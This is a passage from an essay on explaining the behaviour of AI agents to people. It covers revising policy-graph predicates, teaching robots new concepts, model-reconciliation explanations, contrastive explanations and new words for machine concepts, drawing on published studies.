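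Revising the description cannot recover information that was never recorded. The driving data in the previous section included the positions of traffic lights but not their colours, so no choice of predicates could have separated red from green. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise storing all available information before describing it, because the explainee and the questions may change. This lets people replace poorly chosen predicates later, but it doesn't help if the sensors missed the information they need. An expert could not recover the colour afterwards either, but might have known to record it. If the agent is still available, a non-expert can record new data and start over.

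The measurements are a less reliable guide than the claim requires. For the same agent in Random 0, adding what the partner holds to the basic description lowers action entropy more than adding the partner's direction does. Someone guided by action entropy would therefore choose the predicate for what the partner holds, but the copy that plays from the graph recovers only when the direction is added.

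Adding a predicate that has nothing to do with the agent can also lower action entropy. Splitting a state in two can never raise the average action entropy calculated from the same recordings, and it usually lowers it by chance. Suppose an agent went left twice and right twice in some state, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If an irrelevant predicate is true for both left moves and one right move, and false for the other right move, the average entropy falls to 0.69 bits. In the kitchen called Simple, the three extra descriptions slightly lowered the entropy for a program that chose its actions at random, from 2.57 bits to as little as 2.54. A person who revises a description for many rounds should therefore measure its action entropy on episodes that they did not use to build it.

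Gimenez-Abalos proposes measuring reliability by the copy's performance, which is a better guide. It doesn't depend on anyone's list of desires, so a person can't improve it by choosing convenient ones. But the test needs somewhere to run the copy, which is easy to provide in a game but not for recordings of a real car. A copy can also outscore the agent, as one did by about nine points in Random 0, which suggests that the copy plays differently.

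The interpretability score can also rise without any gain in understanding if someone lowers the commitment threshold or adds a vague desire such as "to move". Lowering the threshold can usually be detected because it reduces the reliability score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot one score against the other across many thresholds, so people can compare descriptions without first choosing a threshold. Adding the vague desire keeps the reliability score high, because an agent that is constantly moving will nearly always fulfil it. The calculations don't reveal this problem, but the explainee can see without any expertise that "it intends to move" explains nothing.

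A related objection is that the person who proposes a desire also checks it, and people tend to find what they expect. The counts offer some protection because they can show that the proposal is wrong. In one kitchen, for example, an agent never fulfilled the proposed desire to deliver soup. But the counts can't reveal a better hypothesis that nobody has proposed, and the episode that prompted a hypothesis can't also confirm it. To test whether the agent in Random 0 keeps the counter clear, someone could define a desire to pick up an onion from the counter when the agent's hands are empty, then count how often the agent does this in other episodes.

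A program, rather than a person, could propose the desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise against finding them through statistics alone, because coincidences can produce nonsensical explanations. The explainee would also have to work out why an agent might want what the program had found.

The number of rounds a non-expert needs depends on how the relevant predicates combine. Suppose that only one of 20 candidate predicates matters. Someone who tries them one at a time in random order will need 10.5 attempts on average, while an expert who has narrowed the list to four will need 2.5. That handicap is modest, but if two predicates help only in combination, there are 190 pairs to try, and the average rises to 95.5. A computer could work through either list, since it only has to recount the recordings and rerun the copy. A non-expert has a harder problem when a relevant predicate isn't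 on the list.

### Turning a correction into a predicate

Even a person who knows what to add must express it in a form that a program can evaluate. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which requires the explainee to describe the desires formally. Language models have since removed much of this obstacle.

*InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lets a person teach predicates to a robot in ordinary sentences. The robot proposes an action, such as picking up a plate, and the person either approves it or explains why it won't work, for example because the plate is too large for the gripper. From this explanation, GPT-4 infers that the robot needs a predicate for "small enough to grasp" and that the predicate is false for the plate. It then writes the predicate as a short Python function that uses the positions and sizes of the objects. If the function's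 output later contradicts what the person says, GPT-4 rewrites the function.

In one of their examples, a person's correction repairs a mismatch in reference. GPT-4's function for "on" required the upper block to lie within the edges of the lower one. The person said a red block was on a blue block, but the function returned "false", so GPT-4 changed it to require only that the blocks overlap. The correction moved E(w), the states in which the machine applies the word, closer to H(w), the states in which the person does.

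In simulation, each training run took between 17 and 55 explanatory messages. The robot then completed 73% of the hardest test tasks, which combined unfamiliar objects with new goals. Much of this success came from the learned predicates. A planner based on a language model solved none of these tasks when given only a list of objects and their positions, but it solved 68% when it could also use the predicates and the rules built from them.

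When the robot had to set a table, which involved pushing large objects as well as lifting small ones, it did worse than average on the hardest tasks, with a success rate of only 37%. Starting with predicates from an easier task raised that rate to 100%, so a vocabulary that one person built can save the next person work. On a real robot, the success rate across two kinds of task was 40%, partly because its physical actions failed more often in long tasks.

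Han and colleagues intend the method for non-experts but report no study with any. One person typed the feedback for the real robot. To imitate the variety of real users, the researchers had ChatGPT write three rewordings of each message for one set of simulated tasks. The robot still learned predicates with the same meanings, and their names followed the wording, such as "small enough" in one run and "size OK for gripper" in another. This is promising for a shared code, because the predicates would be named in the user's own words. But a real non-expert may also give a wrong reason, which rewording correct messages doesn't test.

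GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models easily write functions of this length. *PAT-Agent* (2025), a system that turns plain descriptions into formal models that software can check, provides evidence that people can use such help. The researchers report that it helped users formalise a system's properties correctly, in a study whose control group could use any other resource, including language models. However, 30% of the participants already had experience with the underlying software or its modelling language. Everyone also received a clear description of the system at the start, so the study tested how well people could translate a description into formal terms, not whether they could work out what it should contain.

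### Accepting and rejecting a model's proposals

A language model can also suggest the content of the description and leave the person to approve it. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), language models proposed simpler versions of planning problems, and human experts scored them. Most of the names were reasonable, but in some runs the model named an action "eat" when it covered ordering food and cooking it. A non-expert would probably notice this, but would be less likely to notice the more frequent mistake of using more predicates than necessary. In a policy graph, each surplus predicate spreads the same observations over more states.

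In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested how people work with such proposals. A user describes a task for a simulated robot, such as moving "something to drink water out of". GPT-4 then judges whether each of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures is relevant. The robot learns the task from demonstrations in which only the relevant objects remain visible.

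The researchers recruited 18 people from the community around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each person wrote lists of relevant features from scratch and also edited lists that GPT-4 had filled in. Half wrote first and half edited first. Editing was significantly faster, but robots that learned from the edited lists did about as well as robots that learned from GPT-4's unedited lists.

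This may be because most people would agree on what counts as a letter or something to drink from. The researchers chose the correct features themselves, which left no room for personal preferences. Peng and colleagues expect human editing to be more useful where preferences differ or the stakes are high. Their study gave people only one attempt at each list, without showing them how the robot performed. It therefore shows that people can review a description quickly, but did not test whether they can improve one over several rounds.

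The method assumes that people can see every relevant feature and put it into words. Peng and colleagues say that relative position may be hard to capture this way. The partner's direction is a relative position, and it made the difference between a useless copy and a good one in Random 0.

### Learning a missing word from examples

People can often recognise a situation more easily than they can define it. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses this to extend a system's vocabulary of concepts. The earlier system in *Bridging the Gap* could report that its list of concepts was insufficient, but people had to supply the missing concept and examples of it. The newer system finds likely examples itself and asks the user to confirm them.

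In one test, an agent has to make a ladder in a simple version of the game Minecraft. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the vocabulary has no concept for being there. The system could show the user random states and ask whether the agent is in the storage area in each one, but if it were there in 1% of states, the user would have to label about 10,000 states to find 100 examples.

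The system reduces this work by asking how the new concept relates to a known one. The user explains that the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder, which the system can already recognise. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The agent explores at random until it picks up a broken ladder. The state just before this is an example of being in the storage area.
2. The agent takes a few random steps from such states. Most of the states it reaches will also be examples, because it takes time to leave the area.
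3. The system picks other states at random. Most of these will be counterexamples, because the area is small.
4. The user labels the states from steps 2 and 3 with "yes" or "no", and the system trains a classifier on the answers.

Teaching the new concept took 303 labels, or about 25 minutes at five seconds each. When the known concept was less directly connected to the new one, the system needed about 380 labels, and the user also had to draw boxes around the relevant part of 15 or 30 images. The agent then completed the task on all ten maps without entering the storage area. The concept stays in the vocabulary, so later users don't have to teach it again.

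Soni and colleagues tested the method only with a simulated user who never made a mistake. A real person would make some, especially with a concept less clear-cut than being inside a marked area. The user doesn't have to program, but does have to know which events in the task depend on which others. So the method suits people who don't know AI better than it suits the people the claim is about, who don't know the task. It is meant to let users state preferences, but the classifier it produces could serve equally well as a predicate in a policy graph.

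### Knowing what is missing

In all of these experiments, people describe either their own wishes or an obstacle they can see. Users know as well as anyone whether they want the robot to avoid the storage area. Revising a policy graph is harder, because the person has to describe what an unfamiliar agent responds to, and their intuitions about it may be wrong.

A more recent study, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), has the same limitation. Twelve people from a university typed corrections that changed a robot's internal representation of its task, and they rated the method highest on all five questionnaire scales. But the researchers had told them which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. This is good evidence that people like correcting a robot in words when they already know what is wrong.

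A system can sometimes detect that something is missing before the person has named it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until a person pushes it away. The robot assumes that people choose a movement τ with a probability proportional to

e^(β·R(τ))

where R(τ) is how good the movement is according to the features the robot knows about, such as its height above the table. If people choose in line with those features, β is high. If the push makes no sense in terms of those features, the estimate of β is low, and the robot asks the person to teach it a new one. An unfulfilled intention in a policy graph is a similar signal, but the person who pushed the arm knows why they did it.

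The person then teaches the feature by moving the arm, without having to name or define anything. They start where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and move to where it no longer matters. The robot assumes that the feature's value falls along the way, so it treats the earlier of any two positions as having the higher value. A movement of average length, with 31 recorded positions, gives 465 such comparisons, so a few movements can be enough.

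### Experts and non-experts compared

The longer journal version of this work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), compares experts, who were the paper's authors, with 12 non-experts aged 18 to 30. The non-experts had never used the method, but all had a technical background. After practising on one feature and seeing how well the robot had learned it, they taught three others in a simulator: height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. They made ten movements for each feature.

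The features the non-experts taught were much closer to the experts' than to untrained ones. They were somewhat less accurate than the experts', but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). As the paper cautions, this doesn't show that the two groups are equally good. With only 12 non-experts, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

In a further test, non-experts taught the robot the one feature it lacked. The robot then worked out what the person wanted better than when it learned from expert demonstrations without being taught the feature separately. This advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole picture of the task from three features taught by non-experts. Small errors in each feature may have added up, although the simulator also contributed, since several participants complained about having to steer a robot arm with a mouse. For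 policy graphs, this suggests that a non-expert may do better by repairing an expert's description than by writing one from scratch.

The participants had some sense of how well they had done. Those who taught all three features better than average were more confident of success even before they saw the results. But the researchers told everyone which features to teach and showed the results only after all three tasks. Participants didn't have to discover missing features themselves, and they got no second attempt at teaching a feature.

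Other research has tested experts and non-experts separately. *QuickLAP* (2025), for example, which lets people correct a driving agent with words and a steering wheel, ran a pilot with experts and then a larger study with non-experts. Separate tests can show whether non-experts can use a method, but not whether they catch up with experts.

To test the claim properly, researchers would give people with and without knowledge of a task the same recordings and let them revise their descriptions for several rounds. After each round, the researchers would compare how well copies of the agent played from the two groups' graphs. Non-experts might first need training like that in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which gave laypeople about ten minutes' instruction in a structured language for asking about an agent's behaviour and then tested how well they understood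 it. If the non-experts improved more slowly but reached the same level as the experts, the claim would hold for that task. If they stopped improving at a lower level, more rounds would not close the gap.

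## Fitting an explanation to what the explainee already knows

Revising a policy graph leaves much of the work to the explainee. An explainer who knows what the explainee already understands can do some of that work by leaving out familiar facts and supplying missing ones. People do this in ordinary conversation.

### How people adjust their explanations

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), reported in *Attribution in conversational context*, that tested how explanations change with what the listener knows. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report contained facts about George and about the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then told a partner, who was really a researcher, why George had attacked the other person. Some participants believed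 the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither. Participants tended to name a cause they thought the partner didn't know about.

The explainers had all read the same report, so differences in their own knowledge can't account for the result. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that any test of shared knowledge must work this way, keeping the information the same and varying only whether the two people share it. Tailoring an explanation to the listener doesn't seem to be a special social talent. Slugoski and colleagues also looked at high "self-monitors", people who habitually adjust their behaviour to the company they are in, and found them no more likely than others to tailor their explanations, and if anything less likely.

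Whether a sentence is an explanation can depend on what the listener already knows. Miller's survey gives the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains why the water is hot to someone who has just felt it, but to someone who hasn't, it is an argument that the water must be hot.

Some theories make new information part of the definition of explanation. In Halpern and Pearl's formal account, an explanation has to rule out situations that the explainee still considered possible. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reaches a similar result from a simpler assumption, that speakers try to be useful. In its model, the speaker names the cause that would most improve the listener's next decision. Naming a cause the listener already knows usually won't change that decision, so a helpful speaker names another one. But a good explanation sometimes does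 cite a known cause, so an explainer that leaves out everything familiar will sometimes leave out the right answer.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on the listener's interests. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students fitted their explanations to the researcher's presumed interests.

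Listeners take less account of what the other person can see. Keysar et al. (2000) tracked people's eye movements as they listened to a speaker. The listeners looked at objects hidden from the speaker as if the speaker might mean them, and had to use their knowledge of the speaker's view to correct themselves. A player who can see the whole kitchen could make the same mistake with an agent, by taking "the nearest dish" to mean a dish the agent has no information about. An explainer therefore can't rely on the explainee to work out what the agent knows.

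### Explanation as a change to the explainee's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this kind of tailoring into a problem a computer can solve. Earlier systems justified a plan using only their own model of the task: the current situation, the goal, and the possible actions, including what each action requires, achieves and costs. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy. The person also has a model of the task, and the best plan in the system's model may look foolish in theirs.

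On their account, an explanation is a set of changes to the person's model. If M_H is the person's model and π the agent's plan, the system looks for

the smallest set of changes E such that π is an optimal plan in M_H + E

Suppose the soup in the Overcooked kitchen is ready, and the agent, empty-handed beside the pot, walks off to fetch a dish. The player is wrong about three things. They don't know that taking soup requires a dish, they think soup cooks in 10 steps rather than 20, and they think a delivery earns 10 points rather than 20. In the player's model, the agent could take the soup at once, so the trip looks wasteful. Correcting the cooking time or the points would not change this. Once the rule about dishes is added to the model, the agent can no longer take the soup empty-handed, and fetching a dish is the best plan. The explanation therefore gives only that rule and leaves the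 other two errors uncorrected, because they didn't cause the player's confusion.

Several sets of changes may tie for smallest. If the player also believed that the serving counter accepts soup without a dish, correcting that belief would justify the trip just as well. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value such equivalent explanations differently, so counting changes is not enough to choose between them.

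A bigger difficulty is that the system has to know the person's model before it can calculate the changes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead treats a question such as "why not use the other pot?" as an extra constraint on the planning problem, and the system plans again within it. The user can see what their suggestion would lead to without the system having to guess what they believe. But a user who doesn't know about dishes may be just as puzzled by the new plan as by the old one.

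### When the system doesn't know how much the user knows

A system can also use the question as evidence about the user. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, assume that the user's model is the agent's model with some predicates missing, so the user may be unaware of some details but has no false beliefs.

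Removing a predicate from a model also removes it from the requirements of every action, so any plan that works in the agent's model has a counterpart that can work in the user's model. But the user's model also allows plans that would actually fail. The user's foil is one of these, and to refute it, the system has to restore a predicate that makes it fail.

The possible user models form a lattice, a diagram in which each point is a model and each line adds or removes one predicate. The agent's full model is at the bottom and the least informed model is at the top. With n predicates in doubt, a complete lattice contains 2ⁿ models.

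The paper's main example is a Mars rover that plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to a rock and take a sample. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The operator may be unaware of any of four predicates, so there are up to 16 possible models. Suppose the rover would reach the rock with its battery at 60% and its sample store empty.

| Predicate the operator may be missing | True at the rock? | Effect of restoring it |
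|---|---|---|
| Battery above 25% | Yes | The foil still works |
| Battery above 50% | Yes | The foil still works |
| Battery above 75%, which sampling requires | No | The foil fails |
| Sample store full | No | The foil still works |

The foil, the direct route, works in the eight models without the 75% predicate and fails in the other eight. An operator whose model included that predicate would have seen that the route fails and would not have suggested it. So the system can infer that the operator's model lacks the predicate without finding out which of the eight models it is. The system replies that sampling requires a battery above 75% and leaves out the other three predicates.

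The general procedure uses the same reasoning. The system finds the models containing the least knowledge in which the foil works, then looks for an explanation that refutes the foil in those models. That explanation also refutes the foil for anyone who knows more, because extra knowledge can only rule out more plans.

The search becomes harder when the user suggests several foils at once, because one predicate may refute some of them and not others. Finding the smallest set that refutes them all is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut, which repeatedly picks the predicate that makes the fewest changes to the user's model per foil refuted. A predicate that makes four changes and refutes two foils is picked before one that makes three changes and refutes one.

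They tested the method on 30 problems from each of five standard planning tasks, assuming that the user might be missing half of the predicates. Explaining a single foil always took one predicate. With four foils, the best explanations contained about two. In the rover task, restoring every missing predicate would have taken 193 changes on average, while the best explanation for four foils needed only 11. The shortcut found explanations that needed almost as few changes, in 49 seconds instead of 204. The reduction was much smaller in a version of Sokoban with only three predicates in doubt, where the best explanation still needed 136 of the 221 possible changes.

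Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real robot that puts away groceries. The robot handles the medicine and the energy drink itself but asks a person to put the sugar on a high shelf. Its explanation matches the level of detail in the user's question. When a naive user asks why it doesn't finish the job alone, the answer uses a broad predicate, "reachable". An expert who suggests a particular grip on the jar learns that holding it so low would make the robot's arm collide with the table.

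The paper reports no test on people, and an 11-change explanation may be hard to follow. Sreedharan and colleagues note that familiarity and mental effort matter too, but they do not count either when comparing explanations. The method also assumes that users see every consequence of what they know. An operator may know the 75% rule but have misread the battery gauge or not thought about the battery. The system would then give the rule, although the operator needed the battery reading.

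### What it takes to follow an explanation

Telling someone a fact doesn't ensure that they can use it. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, give a logical condition for understanding. They treat an explanation as a tree, with starting points at the top, a claim at the bottom, and steps of reasoning in between. The explainee understands it if and only if

- for every starting point A, the explainee has a justification for A, and
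- for every step from premises A₁, …, Aₙ to a conclusion B, the explainee has a justification for "if A₁, …, Aₙ, then B".

The newcomer doesn't see why the cook stands still when both pots are full of soup. They accept that the pots are full and that the cook has no dish, but they can't justify concluding from this that the cook has nothing useful to do, because they don't know the rule about dishes.

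The explainer can also use the condition to find the problem. After each explanation, the explainee marks which statements they can follow. If the newcomer accepts both starting points but not the conclusion, the problem must be the step between them, and the explainer can add the missing rule. If they also reject a starting point, the explainer can't yet tell whether the step is a problem too. At each turn, the explainer chooses the explanation with the fewest parts that the explainee might not be able to justify, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest steps. It can expand the difficult step or start again with a different explanation.

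Luo and colleagues prove that this conversation can end with the explainee understanding the claim, provided the explainer has an explanation that the explainee could understand. The proof relies on there being finitely many explanations and on the feedback never eliminating a suitable one. The feedback must therefore be accurate, but people are often mistaken about whether they have understood.

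### Familiar words, too many of them

The condition concerns what the explainee can follow, but a person can also fail to learn from statements that are each easy to follow. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) found this in a study of two games, the board game Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently.

The system explains an expert AI player's moves using concepts such as "blocks an opponent win" or "decreases tilt". Online workers who were new to the game practised, played three scored games, watched the expert play, and then played three more. Each group saw different information while watching. The table shows how much each group's average score per move changed. The two games are scored differently, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

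| Information shown with the expert's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move and its estimated value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts, matched to the move by hand-written rules | 0.26 | – |
| Concepts, chosen by the system | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Concepts, filtered | – | 0.03 |
| Concepts, grouped over time | – | 0.10 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | – | 0.16 |

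Explanations that used concepts helped in the Connect 4 study, which had 75 participants in five groups. In the Lunar Lander study, with 105 participants in seven groups, the same kind of explanation was no better than no explanation until the researchers cut it down.

A typical full explanation in Lunar Lander was easy to read. It said that firing the left engine moves the lander closer to the centre, slows it to avoid crashing, reduces its tilt and saves main fuel. Filtering keeps only the concepts that are urgent at that moment. For example, it mentions the lander's sideways position only once the lander has drifted beyond a set distance. Grouping combines a repeated pattern into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. Only filtering and grouping together did significantly better than no explanation, by slightly more than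 one standard deviation. This is a large effect, although each group had only 15 people.

The explanations were probably too generic as well as too long. In the roughly 323,500 examples that Das and colleagues used to train the Lunar Lander system, position, speed and tilt appear together in 99.75% of the explanations, and the only exceptions are for the landing itself. A player who read that firing the left engine reduces tilt would have read the same about the right engine, the main engine and doing nothing. The explanations broke Grice's maxim of Quantity and also gave no reason for choosing one engine over another. The study can't separate these two faults, because filtering makes an explanation both shorter and more specific.

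The filter isn't a general solution either, because an expert chose its cut-offs by watching the trained agent and judging when the lander needed urgent correction. The study measured whether people learned to play, which is related to understanding the agent but isn't the same.

### When a contrast makes an explanation easier

An explainer can also use the foil to decide what to leave out. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* shows how, for agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An office agent has fetched its own staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you do that?" contains six items:

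- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two items remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The other items would be equally true if it had borrowed a colleague's card. When the user doesn't state a foil, the program keeps every item that would help to answer any possible foil, so a vague question gets a longer answer. The program also assumes that the user found the agent's earlier actions unsurprising, since otherwise they would have asked about those first.

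The saving depends on the explainee already knowing the behaviour used as the contrast. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested what happens when the explainee has to learn it first. Participants used branching charts to predict where an agent called Bob would move in a maze. A complete chart showed Bob's move in every case. A contrastive chart showed his move only where it differed from that of another player, Alice, and otherwise indicated that he did the same as her. Participants first memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something was in the way.

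Small charts had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. Participants answered faster with the complete chart than with the contrastive one when both were large and when the complete one was smaller. They also rated small complete charts as easier than contrastive charts of either size. The contrastive chart was never significantly better, even when it was about half the size of the complete one. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

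Halfway through, 98% of participants recalled Alice's rule correctly, but Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping it in mind while reading the chart took extra effort. In conversation, the foil is what the person already expected, so remembering it takes no effort. Participants had learned Alice's rule only a few minutes earlier, so the contrastive chart gave them less to read but required them to recall the rule.

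The charts also describe what Bob does, not why he does it, so the result is weak evidence about answers like the one about the staff card. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people recruited because they failed the practice questions twice. Even the complete chart was therefore too hard for many ordinary readers after brief training.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People can't reliably tell when an explanation has helped them, so a system can't find out just by asking. When Das and colleagues asked participants whether their play had improved, every group tended to agree, including those who had seen no explanation and had not improved. Participants who had seen explanations tended to agree that these had helped them understand the game, whichever kind they had seen. Das and colleagues attribute this to beginners' tendency to overestimate their own ability. Watching an expert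 may also simply feel instructive.

The same pattern appears with foils, the alternatives that an explanation compares with the AI's suggestion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a system that guesses what a person would have chosen and explains how the AI's suggestion differs. People learned somewhat more when the foil was a good guess than when it was picked at random, though the difference was only marginally significant. Participants' opinions of the two did not differ, so people may not notice when an explanation answers a question they would never have asked.

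Two more recent studies suggest the same. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive answers, and that these raised trust, confidence in the system and perceived understanding. Giving an explanation had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. The 2026 study relied on participants' own judgements, so it supports leaving out irrelevant reasons but doesn't show that doing so helped people understand the agent better.

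People don't always prefer shorter explanations. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), 82 people saw example explanations for an agent crossing a map with traps and a monster. They tended to favour explanations of the agent's whole course of action over explanations of its next move. This preference may be sensible, since a single move often makes sense only as part of a plan, but the study doesn't show which explanation would have helped people predict the agent.

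The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed checking understanding within the conversation, through an "examination dialogue". The explainer asks the explainee new questions that they can answer only by applying what they have learned, not by repeating the explanation. After explaining the rover's battery, for instance, the explainer could ask the operator what the rover would do with its battery at 80%. This would give the method of Luo and colleagues better evidence of understanding than a tick beside each statement, but the user would have to take a short test.

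### Choosing a level and adjusting it in conversation

A system can also offer several levels of description and let people choose. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. Explanations for developers use the terms of the programming language, such as which stored plan the program selected. Explanations for designers use beliefs, goals and intentions, and those for end users describe events in terms of the users' own work. The program records what happens at the lowest level, translates these events into the higher levels, and presents them as a story in ordinary sentences. A user can pick any event and ask what caused it.

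The software currently has levels for developers and designers, and the level for end users is future work. The first two are easier to automate because the programming language and the agent's design already define the words to use in an explanation. For end users, somebody has to supply those words from another source, such as written descriptions of how people will use the system. Yan and colleagues' framework shows where this vocabulary would fit but doesn't provide it. An end user who is also a programmer may still want the developer's account, which is a good reason to let people choose their level.

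People adjust the level of an explanation as they give it. Researchers such as Katharina Rohlfing and her colleagues call this co-construction, because explainer and explainee build the explanation together. *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024) studied people teaching others the board game Quarto and interviewed them about what they believed the learner knew at different points. These beliefs became firmer as the explanation went on. The explainers kept track of what the learner had grasped and what was missing, such as some of the rules or what a player needs to win. Later, they believed that some gaps remained but that these would not stop the learner from using what they knew.

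This is Clark and Brennan's standard of understanding well enough for the current purpose. Explainers do not try to remove every difference between their own knowledge and the learner's, and model reconciliation is not designed to do so either. However, the interviews record what explainers believed about the learners, and explainers can be wrong even when they are confident.

Sports commentators explain to an audience that can't reply, so they have to anticipate its questions and answer them while the game continues. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,024 explanations by professional commentators on the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Commentators explain to a typical viewer, though, and can't adjust to any particular one.

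### How tailoring can mislead

An explanation that fits someone's beliefs is easy to accept, whether or not it is true. Chakraborti and colleagues' definition requires the agent's plan to look optimal in the person's changed model, which a false statement could achieve as well as a true one. If a player asks why the agent ignored the right-hand pot, "that pot is broken" would satisfy them even if the pot works. The methods above avoid this by taking their changes from the agent's own model, but this is an additional rule that the aim of making the plan acceptable doesn't require. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation techniques can also be used to deceive, because explaining and deceiving both depend on predicting how a message will change someone's beliefs.

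Even an honest simplification can mislead. The grocery robot couldn't put the sugar on the high shelf because no available grip would have let it both pick up the jar from where it stood on the table and place it on the shelf. The explanation for naive users reduces this to whether the shelf is "reachable". Someone who hears that the shelf is out of reach may conclude that the robot can never use it, and stop asking. They then won't think of moving the jar, which might solve the problem.

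Leaving out a requirement causes a different mistake from merging several facts into one word. An operator who has never heard of the rover's battery limits will expect too much of it, and will find out when it does something unexpected. The grocery user expects too little, and may never find out because they no longer give the robot tasks that would show what it can do. A designer should therefore be more careful with simplifications that make an agent look less capable than it is.

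False details are especially hard to remove if the explainer seems impartial. Miller's survey describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which participants read an account of a car accident and later recalled false assumptions from it as facts when it came from a neutral bystander, but not when it came from the driver. Many people may see a machine as more like the bystander, though the experiment did not test this.

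A wrong guess about the user is less dangerous if the user can see it. The system could begin by stating the expectation it is addressing: "You may have expected me to go straight to the rock." A user who had expected something else could then correct the system. The participants who received random foils had no obvious reason to do so.

A few more words are often enough to make a simplification accurate. "I can't put the jar on the shelf from where it is now" is as easy to read as "the shelf is out of reach", and it is true. The wording can also show whose belief a reason is. Malle and colleagues found that people use small markers for this. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" doesn't show whether the speaker agrees. The robot that opened the microwave with the bread already inside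 should explain its action with "because it thought the bread was outside". This would help the listener find the robot's mistake, whereas "because the bread is outside" would lead them to believe it too.

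## Concepts for which people have no word

An explainer who adapts to a listener still chooses among existing words, but an agent that learned by trial and error may group together situations that no human word covers. The system in *Bridging the Gap* can report that its list of concepts is insufficient, but users can't supply a word that doesn't exist. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should then create a new word, which they call a neologism.

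### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start by assuming, rather than proving, that people and machines divide the world up differently. Let H be the concepts people have and M the concepts a machine has. The two sets overlap, but each contains concepts the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues expect a closer look to reveal differences even in concepts that both sides seem to have, such as "good answer".

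Their second premise is that understanding and controlling a machine both depend on communicating concepts. People must be able to refer to the machine's concepts, and the machine must respond to theirs. Existing words stand for concepts in H, so they describe concepts that only the machine has poorly or not at all.

The standard example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people have yet to work out. But one surprising move is weak evidence for this, because a program can also find such a move by using familiar concepts and looking further ahead.

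A new word can also keep readers from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a neural network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label its concept "sentiment_M", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Similarly, "high_M" would be a reminder not to take "sugar_high" in its everyday sense.

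But a reader couldn't tell from "high_M" where the cut-off is. As the paper acknowledges, being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. The machine applies the new word to some set of states from the start, but people must first learn how to apply it.

### Will the gap close by itself?

One reply is that larger models will come to share our concepts without anyone inventing words. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and code on request, so the overlap between H and M has grown quickly. A defender could add that any good learner should discover the same useful features of the world. Chess offers some support for this. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in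 its network.

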